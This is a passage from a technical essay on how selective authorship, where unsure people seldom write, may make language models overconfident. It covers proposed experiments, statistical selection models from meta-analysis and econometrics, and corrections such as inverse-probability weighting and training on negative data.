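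These results may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' strings predicted which statements fitted the rest of the training data, so a model could lower its loss by using them. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a model gained nothing by using the notice, because every document on the subject repeated the same claim. If this explains the difference, a model will discount hedged claims only to the extent that hedges help it predict the rest of its training data. Hedges often predict little, as in the radiologists' accounts of chest X-rays.

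More hedged text might therefore make a model sound less sure without changing its estimate of whether a drug works. Written-up null results could do more to change that estimate, since "the drug had no effect" is itself a finding rather than a qualification of another one. But the trouble with "is not" may apply to null results too, so a report that gives the measured effect, such as "patients improved by 0.1 points", might teach a model more than one that only denies an effect.

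### Overconfidence in a model trained from scratch

The large models in these experiments had all learned from human writing before the researchers changed the training text. *How do language models learn facts?* avoids this problem because its small models learned from scratch on invented biographies alone. Each biography gives six details, such as a birthplace and an employer, and none contains a statement that a detail is missing.

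The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Their performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal forecaster who knows only these frequencies. Finally, they began to learn facts about particular people, and at the same time became overconfident about people they had never seen.

Nobody had rewarded these models for guessing, and no human raters had favored firm answers, so overconfidence can evidently arise in pretraining alone, from text whose authors always know the answer. But because every model learned from such text, the experiment couldn't show whether the lack of doubt in it contributed. That would have required a second corpus in which some authors didn't know the answer. No published pretraining study seems to have varied how often writers admit ignorance.

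### The missing experiment

The tools for such a study exist. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) includes prompts for inventing people and facts, and the models trained from scratch had only 44 million parameters, so running dozens of them would be affordable. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Invent 100,000 people with several details each, and a population of authors who know some of the details and judge their own knowledge correctly.
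2. Ask the authors questions. Those who are at least 80% sure give an answer and a percentage, those who are less sure give a guess and a percentage, and those with no idea say "I don't know".
3. Build a *full corpus* containing every reply and a *selective corpus* containing only the replies from authors who are at least 80% sure.
4. Train identical models on each corpus, several times with different random starting points.
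5. Test them on facts that appeared often, facts that appeared once and facts that nobody answered.

Removing the unsure authors would also change two other things, the first being the length of the training text. In the earlier example of a thousand readers, only 220 wrote an answer. If a model trained on as much text from those 220 as from all thousand, it would see each confident answer about 4.5 times as often and would learn more facts. Experimenters should therefore replace each missing reply with unrelated text of the same length.

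The other is accuracy, since the people who wrote in that example were right more often than readers in general. Suppose both models have an average confidence of 70%, but the one trained on selective text gets 60% of the questions right and the other gets 50%. Selection would then seem to reduce overconfidence from 20 points to 10, even though it only taught the model more facts. To prevent this, the guesses in the full corpus should concern only people who aren't in the test, so that both corpora contain the same answers about the people who are. Researchers could also run an unmatched version, because anyone choosing training data would want to know the net effect.

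Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Misinformation Without Triggers* how much a matched control can matter. A model they trained on text with false statements about capital cities scored 4.39 points below the base model on a general exam, but a model trained on the same text with the true capitals scored almost as low. The false statements accounted for only 0.31 points of the drop, which could easily be chance. They also trained a second model on the true statements with a different random seed, to measure how much two models disagree when only the seed differs.

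Tian and Rizoiu's study also shows the risk of relying on one measure. When they asked directly about the capitals, eight models favored the false answer 96% to 100% of the time. In a game that depended on the models' yes-or-no answers about the same capitals, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The missing experiment should measure at least three things separately: the signed gap between token-level confidence and accuracy, the same gap for stated confidence, and how often the model abstains on facts it has learned and on facts it hasn't.

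*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) also measured false statements and miscalibration separately, using models fine-tuned on invented biographies and controlling how often each fact appeared.

Both sides of the debate should expect fairly good token-level calibration, except perhaps on questions that only unsure authors could have answered. They disagree more about how the model words its confidence and when it abstains. A model trained on the selective corpus has never seen a percentage below 80 or an admission of ignorance, so it is unlikely to produce many of either. Nobody knows whether a model trained on the full corpus would use low percentages and "I don't know" for facts that the model itself had failed to learn.

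Kang and colleagues' result suggests that if authors said "I don't know" in half of their replies about facts the model failed to learn, the model should decline about half the time on those facts, although it ought to decline nearly always. The rise in how often it declines, from almost zero with the selective corpus to one half, would measure the effect of selection. The remaining gap would measure the effect of learning from authors who know more than the model, which persists even when people who don't know the answer also write. A third corpus with the same admissions attached to random questions would show whether the model had learned when to abstain or only how often.

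To compare the effects of selection and scoring, researchers could post-train two copies of each model in the same way except for the reward. One reward would count only right answers, and the other would also penalize wrong ones. If scoring is the main cause of overclaiming, models from both corpora should behave almost the same, guessing under the first reward and abstaining under the second. If the lack of expressed doubt in the selective corpus has a lasting effect, models trained on it should abstain less under both rewards. It also seems likely that the penalty would work only for models trained on text in which people admit ignorance, because reinforcement learning can't reward a response that a model never produces.

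The size of any effect would depend on how much less often unsure authors write than confident ones, which the researchers set themselves in this experiment. Applying the result to an actual corpus would require estimating that difference for real people.

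## Measuring the missing text with selection models

To estimate how much less often unsure people write, researchers can borrow a method from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Meta-analysts have long had to account for unpublished studies, and they do so with *selection models*, which describe both the quantity of interest and the process that determines which values are observed. An analyst who knows that process can correct for it with simple arithmetic, but analysts can rarely learn it completely from the data.

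### A correction with known weights

Suppose a thousand teams each estimate the effect of the same treatment. The true effect is 0.10 and the standard error is also 0.10, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0 and 0.20. About 17% of the teams get an estimate above 0.196, which is statistically significant, and those estimates average 0.25. If journals published only these, readers would think the treatment was two and a half times as effective as it is.

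If journals also publish one in five of the remaining results, the published average is 0.16:

| Estimate | Studies | Average | Published | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.196 | 169 | 0.25 | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Below 0.196 | 831 | 0.07 | 166 | 5 | 830 |

Counting each of the 166 weaker results five times brings the average back to 0.10, because each one then represents itself and four similar results that nobody published. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. Even a wrong weight can help. An analyst who thought journals published half of the weaker results would get 0.13, and one who thought they published a tenth would get 0.09. But the method wouldn't work if journals published none of the weaker results, because there would be none to weight.

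### Estimating the weights

Usually nobody knows that the share is one in five. *Weight-function models* estimate it together with the effect. In 1992 the statistician Larry Hedges proposed a version that divides p-values into intervals and gives each interval its own relative chance of publication. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if the treatment did nothing.) Jack Vevea and Hedges later let the true effect vary with the characteristics of a study. If $f(y)$ is the distribution of estimates before selection and $w$ is the weight for an estimate's p-value, the published estimates follow

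$$f(y\mid\text{published})=\frac{w(p_y)\,f(y)}{\int w(p_u)\,f(u)\,du}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier equation for written replies, with publication in place of writing. In the example, $w$ is 1 for significant results and 0.2 for the rest, so published estimates are five times as common just above 0.196 as just below it. The model estimates the strength of selection partly from that jump. Its main assumption is that the probability of publication depends only on the p-value and is constant within each p-value interval. Most methods of this kind need many studies, as Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*.

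If journals published only significant results, the model would have to estimate the true effect from the shape of the distribution of published results. The published average would be 0.23 if the true effect were zero, 0.25 if it were 0.10, and 0.28 if it were 0.20. A small error in the published average, or estimates that don't quite follow a normal distribution, could therefore make a useless treatment look effective.

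Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, let the chance of publication $p(x)$ take any shape and showed two ways to estimate it. One uses replications. In the example, 140 of the thousand teams would get a significant result followed by an insignificant one if every team repeated its study, and another 140 would get the same pair in the opposite order. Suppose journals select on the first result only. All 140 pairs that start with a significant result then appear in print, but only 28 of the others do. The ratio between them is the ratio of the publication chances:

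$$\frac{f(b,a)}{f(a,b)}=\frac{p(b)}{p(a)},$$

where $f(b,a)$ is how often a published result $b$ is followed by a replication result $a$.

This uses more information than the replication rate, which can be low even without selection. In the example, a significant result has only a 17% chance of being significant again, even if journals publish everything.

The other approach compares published studies of different sizes. Without selection, results from small studies should vary more than results from large ones but have the same average. If small studies report larger effects on average, selection may have removed their weaker results. This inference assumes that the true effect is unrelated to study size, which is false if researchers use larger samples when they expect smaller effects.

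Andrews and Kasy used data from replication projects in experimental economics and psychology to estimate that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Comparing psychology's Registered Reports with its ordinary papers implies a similar ratio. In research on minimum wages, results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on treating children for worms, the estimate was that insignificant results were more likely to be published, but it was too imprecise to rule out no selection at all.

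Both methods estimate only the ratio between publication chances. Halving every study's chance of publication would leave the published distribution unchanged, so we can't tell from the published results how many studies are missing. The ratio is still enough to correct an average, since weights of 2 and 10 give the same average as weights of 1 and 5.

### Models with a hidden tendency to appear

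The economist James Heckman developed a model for cases such as wages, which researchers observe only for people who have a job. It has one equation for the value and another for whether anyone sees it:

$$y_i=x_i\beta+\varepsilon_i,\qquad z_i=v_i\gamma+u_i,$$

where $y_i$ is visible only if $z_i$ is above zero. Here $x_i$ contains what predicts a person's wage, and $v_i$ contains what predicts whether they work. The two error terms, $\varepsilon_i$ and $u_i$, cover everything else. If something unmeasured, such as ambition, raises both wages and the chance of working, the errors have a positive correlation $\rho$, and the wages we see are too high on average:

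$$\mathbb{E}[y_i\mid\text{seen}]=x_i\beta+\rho\sigma\,\lambda(v_i\gamma),\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) describes the usual procedure. An analyst first estimates everyone's chance of being seen, then calculates each person's $\lambda$ and includes it as an extra variable when predicting the outcome.

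Heckman's model assumes that the two errors jointly follow a normal distribution. To be reliable, it also needs a variable that affects whether a value is seen but not the value itself. Economists have used the number of young children at home, which may keep a parent out of work without changing the wage they could earn. Without such a variable, $\lambda$ depends on the same facts as the wage, often almost linearly, and the model can barely separate selection from an ordinary effect of those facts. Using a variable that doesn't actually meet this condition can also make the results unreliable, according to *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023).

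The statistician John Copas adapted the idea to publication bias. In his model, study $i$ has a true effect $\mu_i$, a standard error $s_i$ and a hidden tendency to be published, $z_i$:

$$y_i=\mu_i+s_i\varepsilon_i,\qquad z_i=\gamma_0+\frac{\gamma_1}{s_i}+\delta_i,\qquad \mathrm{corr}(\varepsilon_i,\delta_i)=\rho.$$

Journals publish the study if $z_i$ is above zero. A higher $\gamma_0$ makes publication more likely for every study, while $\gamma_1$ favors precise ones. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much a high estimate due to luck helps a study get published, and there is no publication bias if $\rho$ is zero. The model assumes that errors are normal and that the chance of publication rises gradually, whereas in the example it jumped at 0.196.

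Data often can't determine all three parameters at once. The standard workaround, described in *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model* (2020), is to try a grid of values for $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$. In the example, where journals publish about a third of the studies, a Copas model with $\rho$ of about 0.55 would also turn a true effect of 0.10 into a published average of 0.16. That average and the share published are therefore not enough to distinguish gradual selection from a strict threshold.

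### When the assumed process is wrong

*Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias* (2020) tested the method on simulated meta-analyses of 30 studies, about 70% of which were published. The method worked best when the simulation selected studies the way Copas assumes. When publication depended on statistical significance, the bias was about 7% of the true effect, rising to about 30% when effects varied more between studies. When selection depended directly on the estimate divided by its standard error, the method seemed to fail completely, especially when effects varied more.

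Hu and colleagues make the same criticism of selection models in general. Different models give different results, and a meta-analysis rarely contains enough information to show which one is right. One response is to ask how large the bias could be under any selection process of a broad type. Copas and Dan Jackson derived such a limit in 2004:

$$|\text{bias}|\le\frac{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{\varphi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr)}{p}.$$

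Here $p$ is the share of studies published, and $\sigma_i$ combines the standard error of study $i$ with the real variation between studies. In the example, every $\sigma_i$ is 0.10 and $p$ is about 0.33, so the bias is at most 0.11. Since the published average is 0.16, the true effect is between 0.05 and 0.27, a wide range that still excludes zero.

The limit assumes that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Hu and colleagues show that selection on significance can violate this assumption, and offer a numerical method that covers more kinds of selection. The analyst also has to know or guess $p$. Knowing it is possible for TESS because the program keeps a list of its experiments.

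*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested several corrections for nonresponse on a Norwegian survey about work during the 2020 lockdown, using government records that showed the employment outcomes of people who hadn't replied. Adjusting for observable characteristics did little to remove the differences between participants and nonparticipants, and some common weighting methods made the bias worse. Methods that allowed for unobserved differences, including selection models, gave ranges that were either wide or far from the truth. Even assumptions that seemed weak sometimes led to badly wrong answers.

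### From published studies to written replies

Most parts of these models have a counterpart in text:

| Publication bias | Selective authorship |
|---|---|
| A completed study | A person who has read a question |
| The effect | The person's belief and its chance of being right |
| Publication | Writing |
| The p-value | Felt confidence |
| A list of all funded studies | Forced-response data |

A weight-function model for text would group people by how sure they feel and estimate how likely each group is to write. A Copas model would include a hidden tendency to write that is correlated with confidence. A Heckman model would use one equation to predict a reader's confidence and another to predict whether that reader posts.

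One weakness of the analogy is that a reply has no standard error. In a meta-analysis, the analyst uses the standard error to work out how widely estimates would scatter by chance, and so what their distribution should look like before selection. A stated confidence of 80% can't be used this way, because two people with identical evidence may feel differently sure. Comparing small and large studies, as Andrews and Kasy do, has no obvious equivalent for forum posts.

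Publication also has a well-known threshold at a p-value of 0.05, but people have no agreed level of confidence at which they start to write. The chance of writing may not even rise steadily with confidence. In Cheatham's studies, people advocated their opinions least when they felt moderately certain. Earnings surveys have a similar problem. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) cite evidence in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* that people with the lowest and highest earnings are the least likely to report them. A selection model should therefore estimate a separate rate of writing for each level of confidence instead of assuming a steady rise.

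Another difference is that one author makes many claims. A reply about a boiler may contain a firm diagnosis and three guesses about how to fix it, and the author may post the guesses only because of the diagnosis. Some authors write thousands of replies. Treating each claim as a separate study would make the data seem much more informative than they are, and the results would mostly reflect the habits of prolific authors.

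The hardest problem is that nobody can list the questions people chose not to write about. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes this problem in reports of events such as drug side effects, where the observed count depends on both the true number of events and the chance of reporting. Five posts that say "I don't know" could come from 500 people who each had a 1% chance of posting, or from 50 who each had a 10% chance. If there are no posts, any number of people could have not known the answer.

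According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), when a value affects whether anyone sees it, researchers can't infer what the full population looks like from the selected data without strong assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationship.

### The thousand readers again

The earlier example of a thousand readers shows how much depends on knowing who felt sure. With writing rates of 40% and 4%, each confident answer represents 2.5 readers and each doubtful one represents 25. The weighted accuracy (right answers divided by all answers) is

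$$\frac{2.5\times190+25\times11}{2.5\times200+25\times20}=\frac{750}{1{,}000}=75\%,$$

which is what we would have found by making everyone answer. Without weights, it is 91%.

The correction works only if the analyst can tell from the text which authors were doubtful. Suppose half of the 20 doubtful authors leave out their hedges, whether or not they are right. The analyst then gives those ten a weight of 2.5 instead of 25, and the estimate rises to 81%. The estimate also rises to 81% if 20 of the 200 confident authors write "I think" out of politeness, because the analyst then gives those 20 ten times too much weight.

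If the text reveals nothing about confidence, the analyst can still calculate *worst-case bounds*. Chen and colleagues restate a result by the economist Charles Manski, who proposed replacing every missing value with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Here, 201 people gave right answers and 780 gave none. If all 780 would have been wrong, the accuracy of the readers is 20.1%. If all of them would have been right, it is 98.1%:

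$$0.201\le\text{accuracy}\le0.201+0.780=0.981.$$

The width of the range equals the share of readers who stayed silent, so collecting more threads of the same kind doesn't narrow it. In the boiler thread, where six in a thousand readers replied, the range would be 99.4 percentage points wide.

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the silent readers would have been right no more often than those who wrote, the upper limit falls to 91%. If the question has only two possible answers and the silent readers would have been right at least half the time, the lower limit rises to 59%. Both assumptions seem reasonable here, but the Norwegian survey is a reason not to trust an assumption only because it seems reasonable.

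Chen and colleagues suggest using information that exists for everyone, including people who gave no answer. They studied customer-service conversations in which only some customers rated the service. A language model read each transcript and judged, for example, how satisfied the customer was. These judgments could be inaccurate, but among customers with the same true satisfaction and other known characteristics, they had to be unrelated to whether a customer gave a rating. Chen and colleagues call such a measurement a *weak shadow variable*. In experiments that combined real conversations with simulated missing ratings, it narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

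For the thousand readers, a shadow variable might be whether someone keeps searching for an answer after leaving the page. Suppose a survey of the 220 authors shows that 30% of the confident ones and 60% of the doubtful ones kept searching, while the site's logs show that 45% of all thousand readers did. If confident and doubtful readers search at the same rates whether or not they write, half of the readers must have been confident, because

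$$0.5\times30\%+0.5\times60\%=45\%.$$

The analyst could then combine the two groups' accuracy and get 75% without knowing how often either group writes. However, people who posted an answer may feel less need to keep looking, which would break the assumption. The estimate for doubtful readers would also come from only 20 authors.

A more flexible method is to simulate the whole process. In *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026) simulated populations, then removed people or results as the selection process would. They trained a neural network to infer the full population's properties from what remained. In simulations based on a study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich, the network estimated the infection rate more accurately than inverse-probability weighting when some test results were missing.

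Researchers could similarly simulate readers who differ in what they know and how sure they feel, and who decide whether to post. The simulation could include authors who write many replies, which is hard to represent in a formula. Arruda and colleagues also test whether the real data look like the simulated data. A poor match would show that the simulation is wrong, but even a wrong simulation could match well, because very different numbers of silent readers can produce the same posts.

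### Selection models for language models

Researchers have applied some of these ideas to language models and other AI systems, though mostly to other questions. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) modeled people's choice of what to mention when they label a photograph. Its algorithm separated what was in the image from what people thought worth mentioning, and improved image classification and captioning. The method could use the image as evidence of what people left out, but there is no equivalent evidence for a belief that nobody wrote down.

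Two 2022 papers, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* and *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, studied selection in training data by examining how language models choose between male and female pronouns when the text doesn't give a person's gender. In the causal structure these papers consider, the selected text alone isn't enough to work out how gender and context are related in the wider population, so researchers need further assumptions or outside data. The same limit applies to confidence if confidence influences who writes.

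Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treated a classifier's abstentions as missing data and asked how accurate it would be if it couldn't abstain. A classifier that sorts photographs into categories, for example, might abstain on the hardest ones, which would make its accuracy on the rest misleadingly high.

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show how large the uncertainty can be. Because gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, its accuracy if it had answered every question could be anywhere from 22% to 74%. o4-mini abstained on 1%, so its range is only 24% to 25%.

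Choe and colleagues prove that evaluators can improve on these bounds under two conditions. The test questions must be independent of the training data, and the classifier must have some chance of answering every one of them. If it always declines a certain kind of question, its answers to that kind could be arbitrarily bad without evaluators being able to tell. When both conditions hold, evaluators can use *doubly robust* estimators, which combine a prediction of the missing scores with an estimate of the chance of abstention and work if either one is right.

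Classifiers that abstain pose an easier problem than selective authorship. A classifier can't see the correct answer to a new question, so its decision to abstain depends only on the question, which the evaluator also has. A forum reader decides whether to reply based partly on private knowledge. Chatbots may fall in between. If a model reasons before it responds, a bad line of reasoning could lead it to abstain and would also have led to a wrong answer. Abstention would then depend on more than the question, and the proof for classifiers would no longer apply.

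*RAW* (2026) uses the randomness in chatbots' responses. Because a deployed model may refuse a prompt but answer a nearly identical one, researchers can use a doubly robust estimator to compare what users do after a refusal with what they do after an answer. The method needs only conversation logs. It measures how refusals affect whether people keep using the chatbot, but a similar comparison might show how people react to "I don't know".

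Ordinary evaluations often handle abstention more simply than selection models do. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then checks whether the results change when each refusal is replaced with the most common response to that question. This check is useful, but it assumes the missing responses would have been typical, and selection models are mainly for cases where they wouldn't have been.

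No published study seems to have fitted a selection model for authors' confidence to a language model's training corpus.

### Asking people who would have stayed silent

Forced-response data could replace many of these assumptions with measurements. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) collected such data for music in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*. Users of Yahoo's internet radio service normally chose which songs to rate. For the study, 5,400 of them also rated ten songs selected at random. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs than for the songs users chose themselves.

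That difference arose partly because users could influence which songs the station played. But many also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. For songs they loved, 94% said they gave a rating very often, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Adding a simple model of whether users chose to rate a song significantly improved predictions of how they would rate the random songs. The study measured preference rather than confidence, but it shows that a modest random sample can reveal a bias that would go unnoticed in millions of voluntary ratings.

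The closest precedent for factual knowledge is a small experiment in *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control* (Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers, 2017). The 83 participants rated the difficulty of a hundred two-choice general-knowledge questions and each answered 25 of them. People who could choose their questions were right 86% of the time, compared with 67% for people who received a random selection. The advantage remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question, so it didn't come only from choosing easy questions.

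Seven of the hundred questions got no answers from the group that could choose which to answer. A corpus of that group's answers would contain nothing about those seven questions, although the other group's answers showed what people knew about them. Bennett and colleagues fitted a joint model in which people's sense of what they know affects both the questions they choose and their answers. It reproduced the direction of the effect but underestimated its size, predicting 79% accuracy for the people who chose. The experiment required everyone to answer 25 questions, so it measured which questions people prefer and not whether they would write anything at all.

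A study of selective authorship could combine forced answers with a real decision to write:

1. Draw a random sample of new questions from a question-and-answer site before anyone has replied, using questions whose answers experts can check.
2. Recruit a random sample of the site's regular readers and give each of them ten of the questions.
3. Ask for an answer to every question, the probability that it is right, and how likely the reader would be to post it.
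4. Randomly offer some readers nothing, some a small payment and some a larger one for posting a reply on the site. Pay the same for any honest reply, including "I don't know".
5. Record who posts and what they write, then compare their posts with the forced answers and with the replies that other people leave.

Asking people how sure they are could change what they post, so half the participants should decide whether to post before seeing the survey. All participants would also have to work without a chatbot, or the study would partly measure the chatbot's confidence.

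Steps 3 and 5 would directly estimate how likely people are to write at each level of confidence. With the writing rates from the thousand-reader example, a thousand forced answers from confident people and a thousand from doubtful people would probably put the ratio between the two rates between 7 and 14. Using those ratios to weight the 220 written answers gives an accuracy of 72% to 78% for all readers. This calculation treats every answer as independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater. If actual writing rates are ten times lower, researchers would need about ten times as many answers for the same precision.

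An easier version follows the logic of Andrews and Kasy's replications. For each reply on the site, researchers would ask its author and one randomly chosen reader of the same question how sure they are. In the example, about 100 pairs would have a confident author and a doubtful reader, and about 10 would have the reverse. The ratio between these counts is 10, the same as the ratio between the writing rates, and researchers can find it without knowing how many people read the question.

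The payments are the variable Heckman's model needs, because they should affect whether people write but not what they believe. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) describes this use of randomized incentives in surveys. Suppose a payment raises the writing rate from 40% to 60% among confident readers and from 4% to 40% among doubtful ones. The number of answers rises from 220 to 500, and their accuracy falls from 91% to 79%. Because the offers were randomized, the fall in accuracy is evidence that the payment changed who writes.

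The payment alone doesn't show how accurate the other 500 readers would be. Extending the trend in a straight line until everyone writes gives an accuracy estimate of 57% for the whole group. Assuming instead that the other 500 are as accurate as the 280 whom the payment persuaded gives 74%, which happens to be close to the true 75%. Researchers could use the forced answers to check which assumption holds, then apply it with more confidence where they have only payments and posts.

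Payments don't always make respondents more representative. On the employer-review site Glassdoor, incentives made ratings less extreme. People who reviewed without an incentive were 4 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1 point more likely to give one star, according to Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It*. In the Norwegian survey, however, larger payments increased both participation and bias, because the people they persuaded differed even more from those who still didn't respond.

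Dutz and colleagues traced the problem to two groups of nonparticipants, those who had seen the invitation and declined and those who had never seen it. The two groups' employment outcomes differed from participants' outcomes in opposite directions. A model that used both payments and the timing of reminders to separate the groups gave more accurate estimates.

The same distinction matters on a forum, where someone who reads a question without answering may be unsure, while an expert who never opens the page may know the answer. Payments would mostly affect whether readers answer, and notifications would mostly affect whether experts see the question, so the study should randomize both. If notifications brought in many experts, some of the missing text would turn out to be confident answers that people would have written if they had seen the question.

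## Correcting the bias in pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers can intervene before, during or after pretraining. Changing the corpus, or how heavily each text is weighted in training, can undo some of the selection. Later changes mostly address its effects, such as a confident tone or a failure to abstain, but they have much more experimental support.

### Giving rare replies more weight

Pretraining usually weights every token equally. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) notes that, with unlimited data, equal weights lead a model to the true distribution behind its data. If people wrote that data selectively, the distribution reflects their decisions about whether to write, so more text of the same kind would make the model reproduce the selection more exactly.

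Inverse-probability weighting, which corrects averages in meta-analysis, can also be built into the training objective. If $\pi(x_i,y_i)$ is the propensity to write reply $y_i$ in context $x_i$, the weighted loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i \frac{1}{\pi(x_i,y_i)}\,\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Take the earlier example, in which 40% of readers who know the answer post it and 1% of the others post "I don't know". With 500 readers in each group, the thread has 200 answers and five admissions of ignorance, or 2.4%. Weights of 2.5 for answers and 100 for admissions restore the rate among all the readers:

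$$\frac{5\times100}{5\times100+200\times2.5}=50\%.$$

This corrects the selection only if the weights are right. A developer who thought 2% of the unsure readers had posted would use a weight of 50 and get 33%. *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019) points out that when data are missing not at random, the dataset doesn't reveal the true propensities. To estimate them, a developer would have to require answers from silent readers.

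A partial correction may not achieve much. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from testing models rather than training them. A test that included only problems the models had solved overestimated how often their answers follow their written reasoning. Weighting those problems by their number of steps, a rough guide to difficulty, removed 23% of the overestimate, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

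Large weights also make the learned rate unstable. In the example, five replies carry half of the total weight. If three or seven unsure readers had happened to post instead of five, the model would have learned a rate of 38% or 58%. The 205 weighted replies provide only as much information as about 20 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. Capping the weights at 20 raises the effective sample size to 111, but the learned rate falls to 17%, so much of the bias returns. A weight of 100 also amplifies everything else in a reply, including its jokes and spelling mistakes.

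No one seems to have weighted a pretraining corpus by the propensity to write. *FAST* (2022) uses a related method to resample the training examples for a text generator. A classifier estimates how likely a text is to have some linguistic attribute in its context, and the method samples unlikely combinations of attribute and context more often. This balances the kinds of text people wrote but doesn't account for people who wrote nothing.

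### Whether the weights keep their effect

Even correct weights may not change the finished model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained neural networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network chose "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they made almost no difference. The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a small language model, when it was trained to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. For the most extreme weights, the effect took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

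The likely reason is that a large network can fit every training example. Once the loss on a photograph is close to zero, multiplying that loss by 256 changes very little. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for very wide networks. If the example weights settle at values above zero and training continues long enough, the weighted model ends up close to the unweighted one. Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely, changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data.

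Byrd and Lipton found that one form of regularization restored some of the weights' influence. But the size of the correction then depends on how strong the regularization is, and they knew of no principled way to choose that strength. Removing examples from one class, instead of giving them less weight, did have a lasting effect.

These results probably matter less for pretraining. Xu, Ye and Ruan showed in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) that, for simple models, weights change how fast a model learns, but they change what it finally learns only if it can't separate the classes perfectly. A corpus contains many conflicts that a model can't resolve, since similar questions get an answer in one thread and "I don't know" in another. A model could still memorize each thread separately, but pretraining normally ends long before a model has memorized most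 of its corpus.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Beyond Data Schedule*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. Accuracy on the general exam MMLU rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%. Both runs used the same text, so the change in weight caused these gains. Larger weights raised math accuracy further but eventually lowered the MMLU score. The largest weight was only seven times the smallest, so the experiment doesn't show what a weight of 100 would do.

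Reweighting can't recover text that nobody wrote. If only 50 readers can't answer a question and each has a 1% chance of admitting it, there is a 61% chance that none of them will. Giving admissions a weight of 100 would then have no effect, because there would be none to weight. Filtering a corpus or changing its mixture of sources has the same limit, because both are special cases of reweighting (*DataFlex*, 2026).

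### Adding what people left out

Developers could instead collect the missing text, for example by paying a random sample of readers to reply even when they don't know the answer. This would correct the selection bias for the questions those readers are asked. It would also show which questions most people can't answer, which a forum thread doesn't. But no one seems to have tried it in pretraining, and the questions people can't answer only partly overlap with those a model can't.

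Failed experiments are easier to use because a failure is a fact about the world. If a reaction doesn't produce a certain molecule, that is true for every chemist and every model. Yet chemists seldom publish such results. The review *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* reports this and suggests that electronic lab notebooks could make the results easier to share.

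Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, tested the value of failures. They started with a model that had learned to predict the products of reactions from US patents, which mostly record successes. They then trained a simple classifier to tell successful reactions from failed ones and used it to reward the model's predictions in reinforcement learning. For comparison, they gave the same starting model ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on successful reactions that were not in the training data:

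| Training examples available | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, ordinary fine-tuning didn't improve on the starting model, while the method that used failures gained 3.7 percentage points. With 220 successes, ordinary fine-tuning did better. The extra 198 successes therefore helped much more than 748 failures, which makes sense because a success identifies the product, while a failure rules out only one possibility.

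These failures came from a controlled dataset based on computer predictions. The gains were smaller on real laboratory screening data, where validation accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% when successes were scarce and from 87.7% to 89.1% when they were more plentiful. The two approaches differ in both training method and data, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning itself. Toniato and colleagues measured accuracy, and their results don't show whether the model became less overconfident.

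The choice of failures to train on also matters. Toniato and colleagues note that a model learns little from chemicals paired with random, unrelated products. The useful failures are plausible reactions that a chemist might have expected to work, and selective publication removes these.

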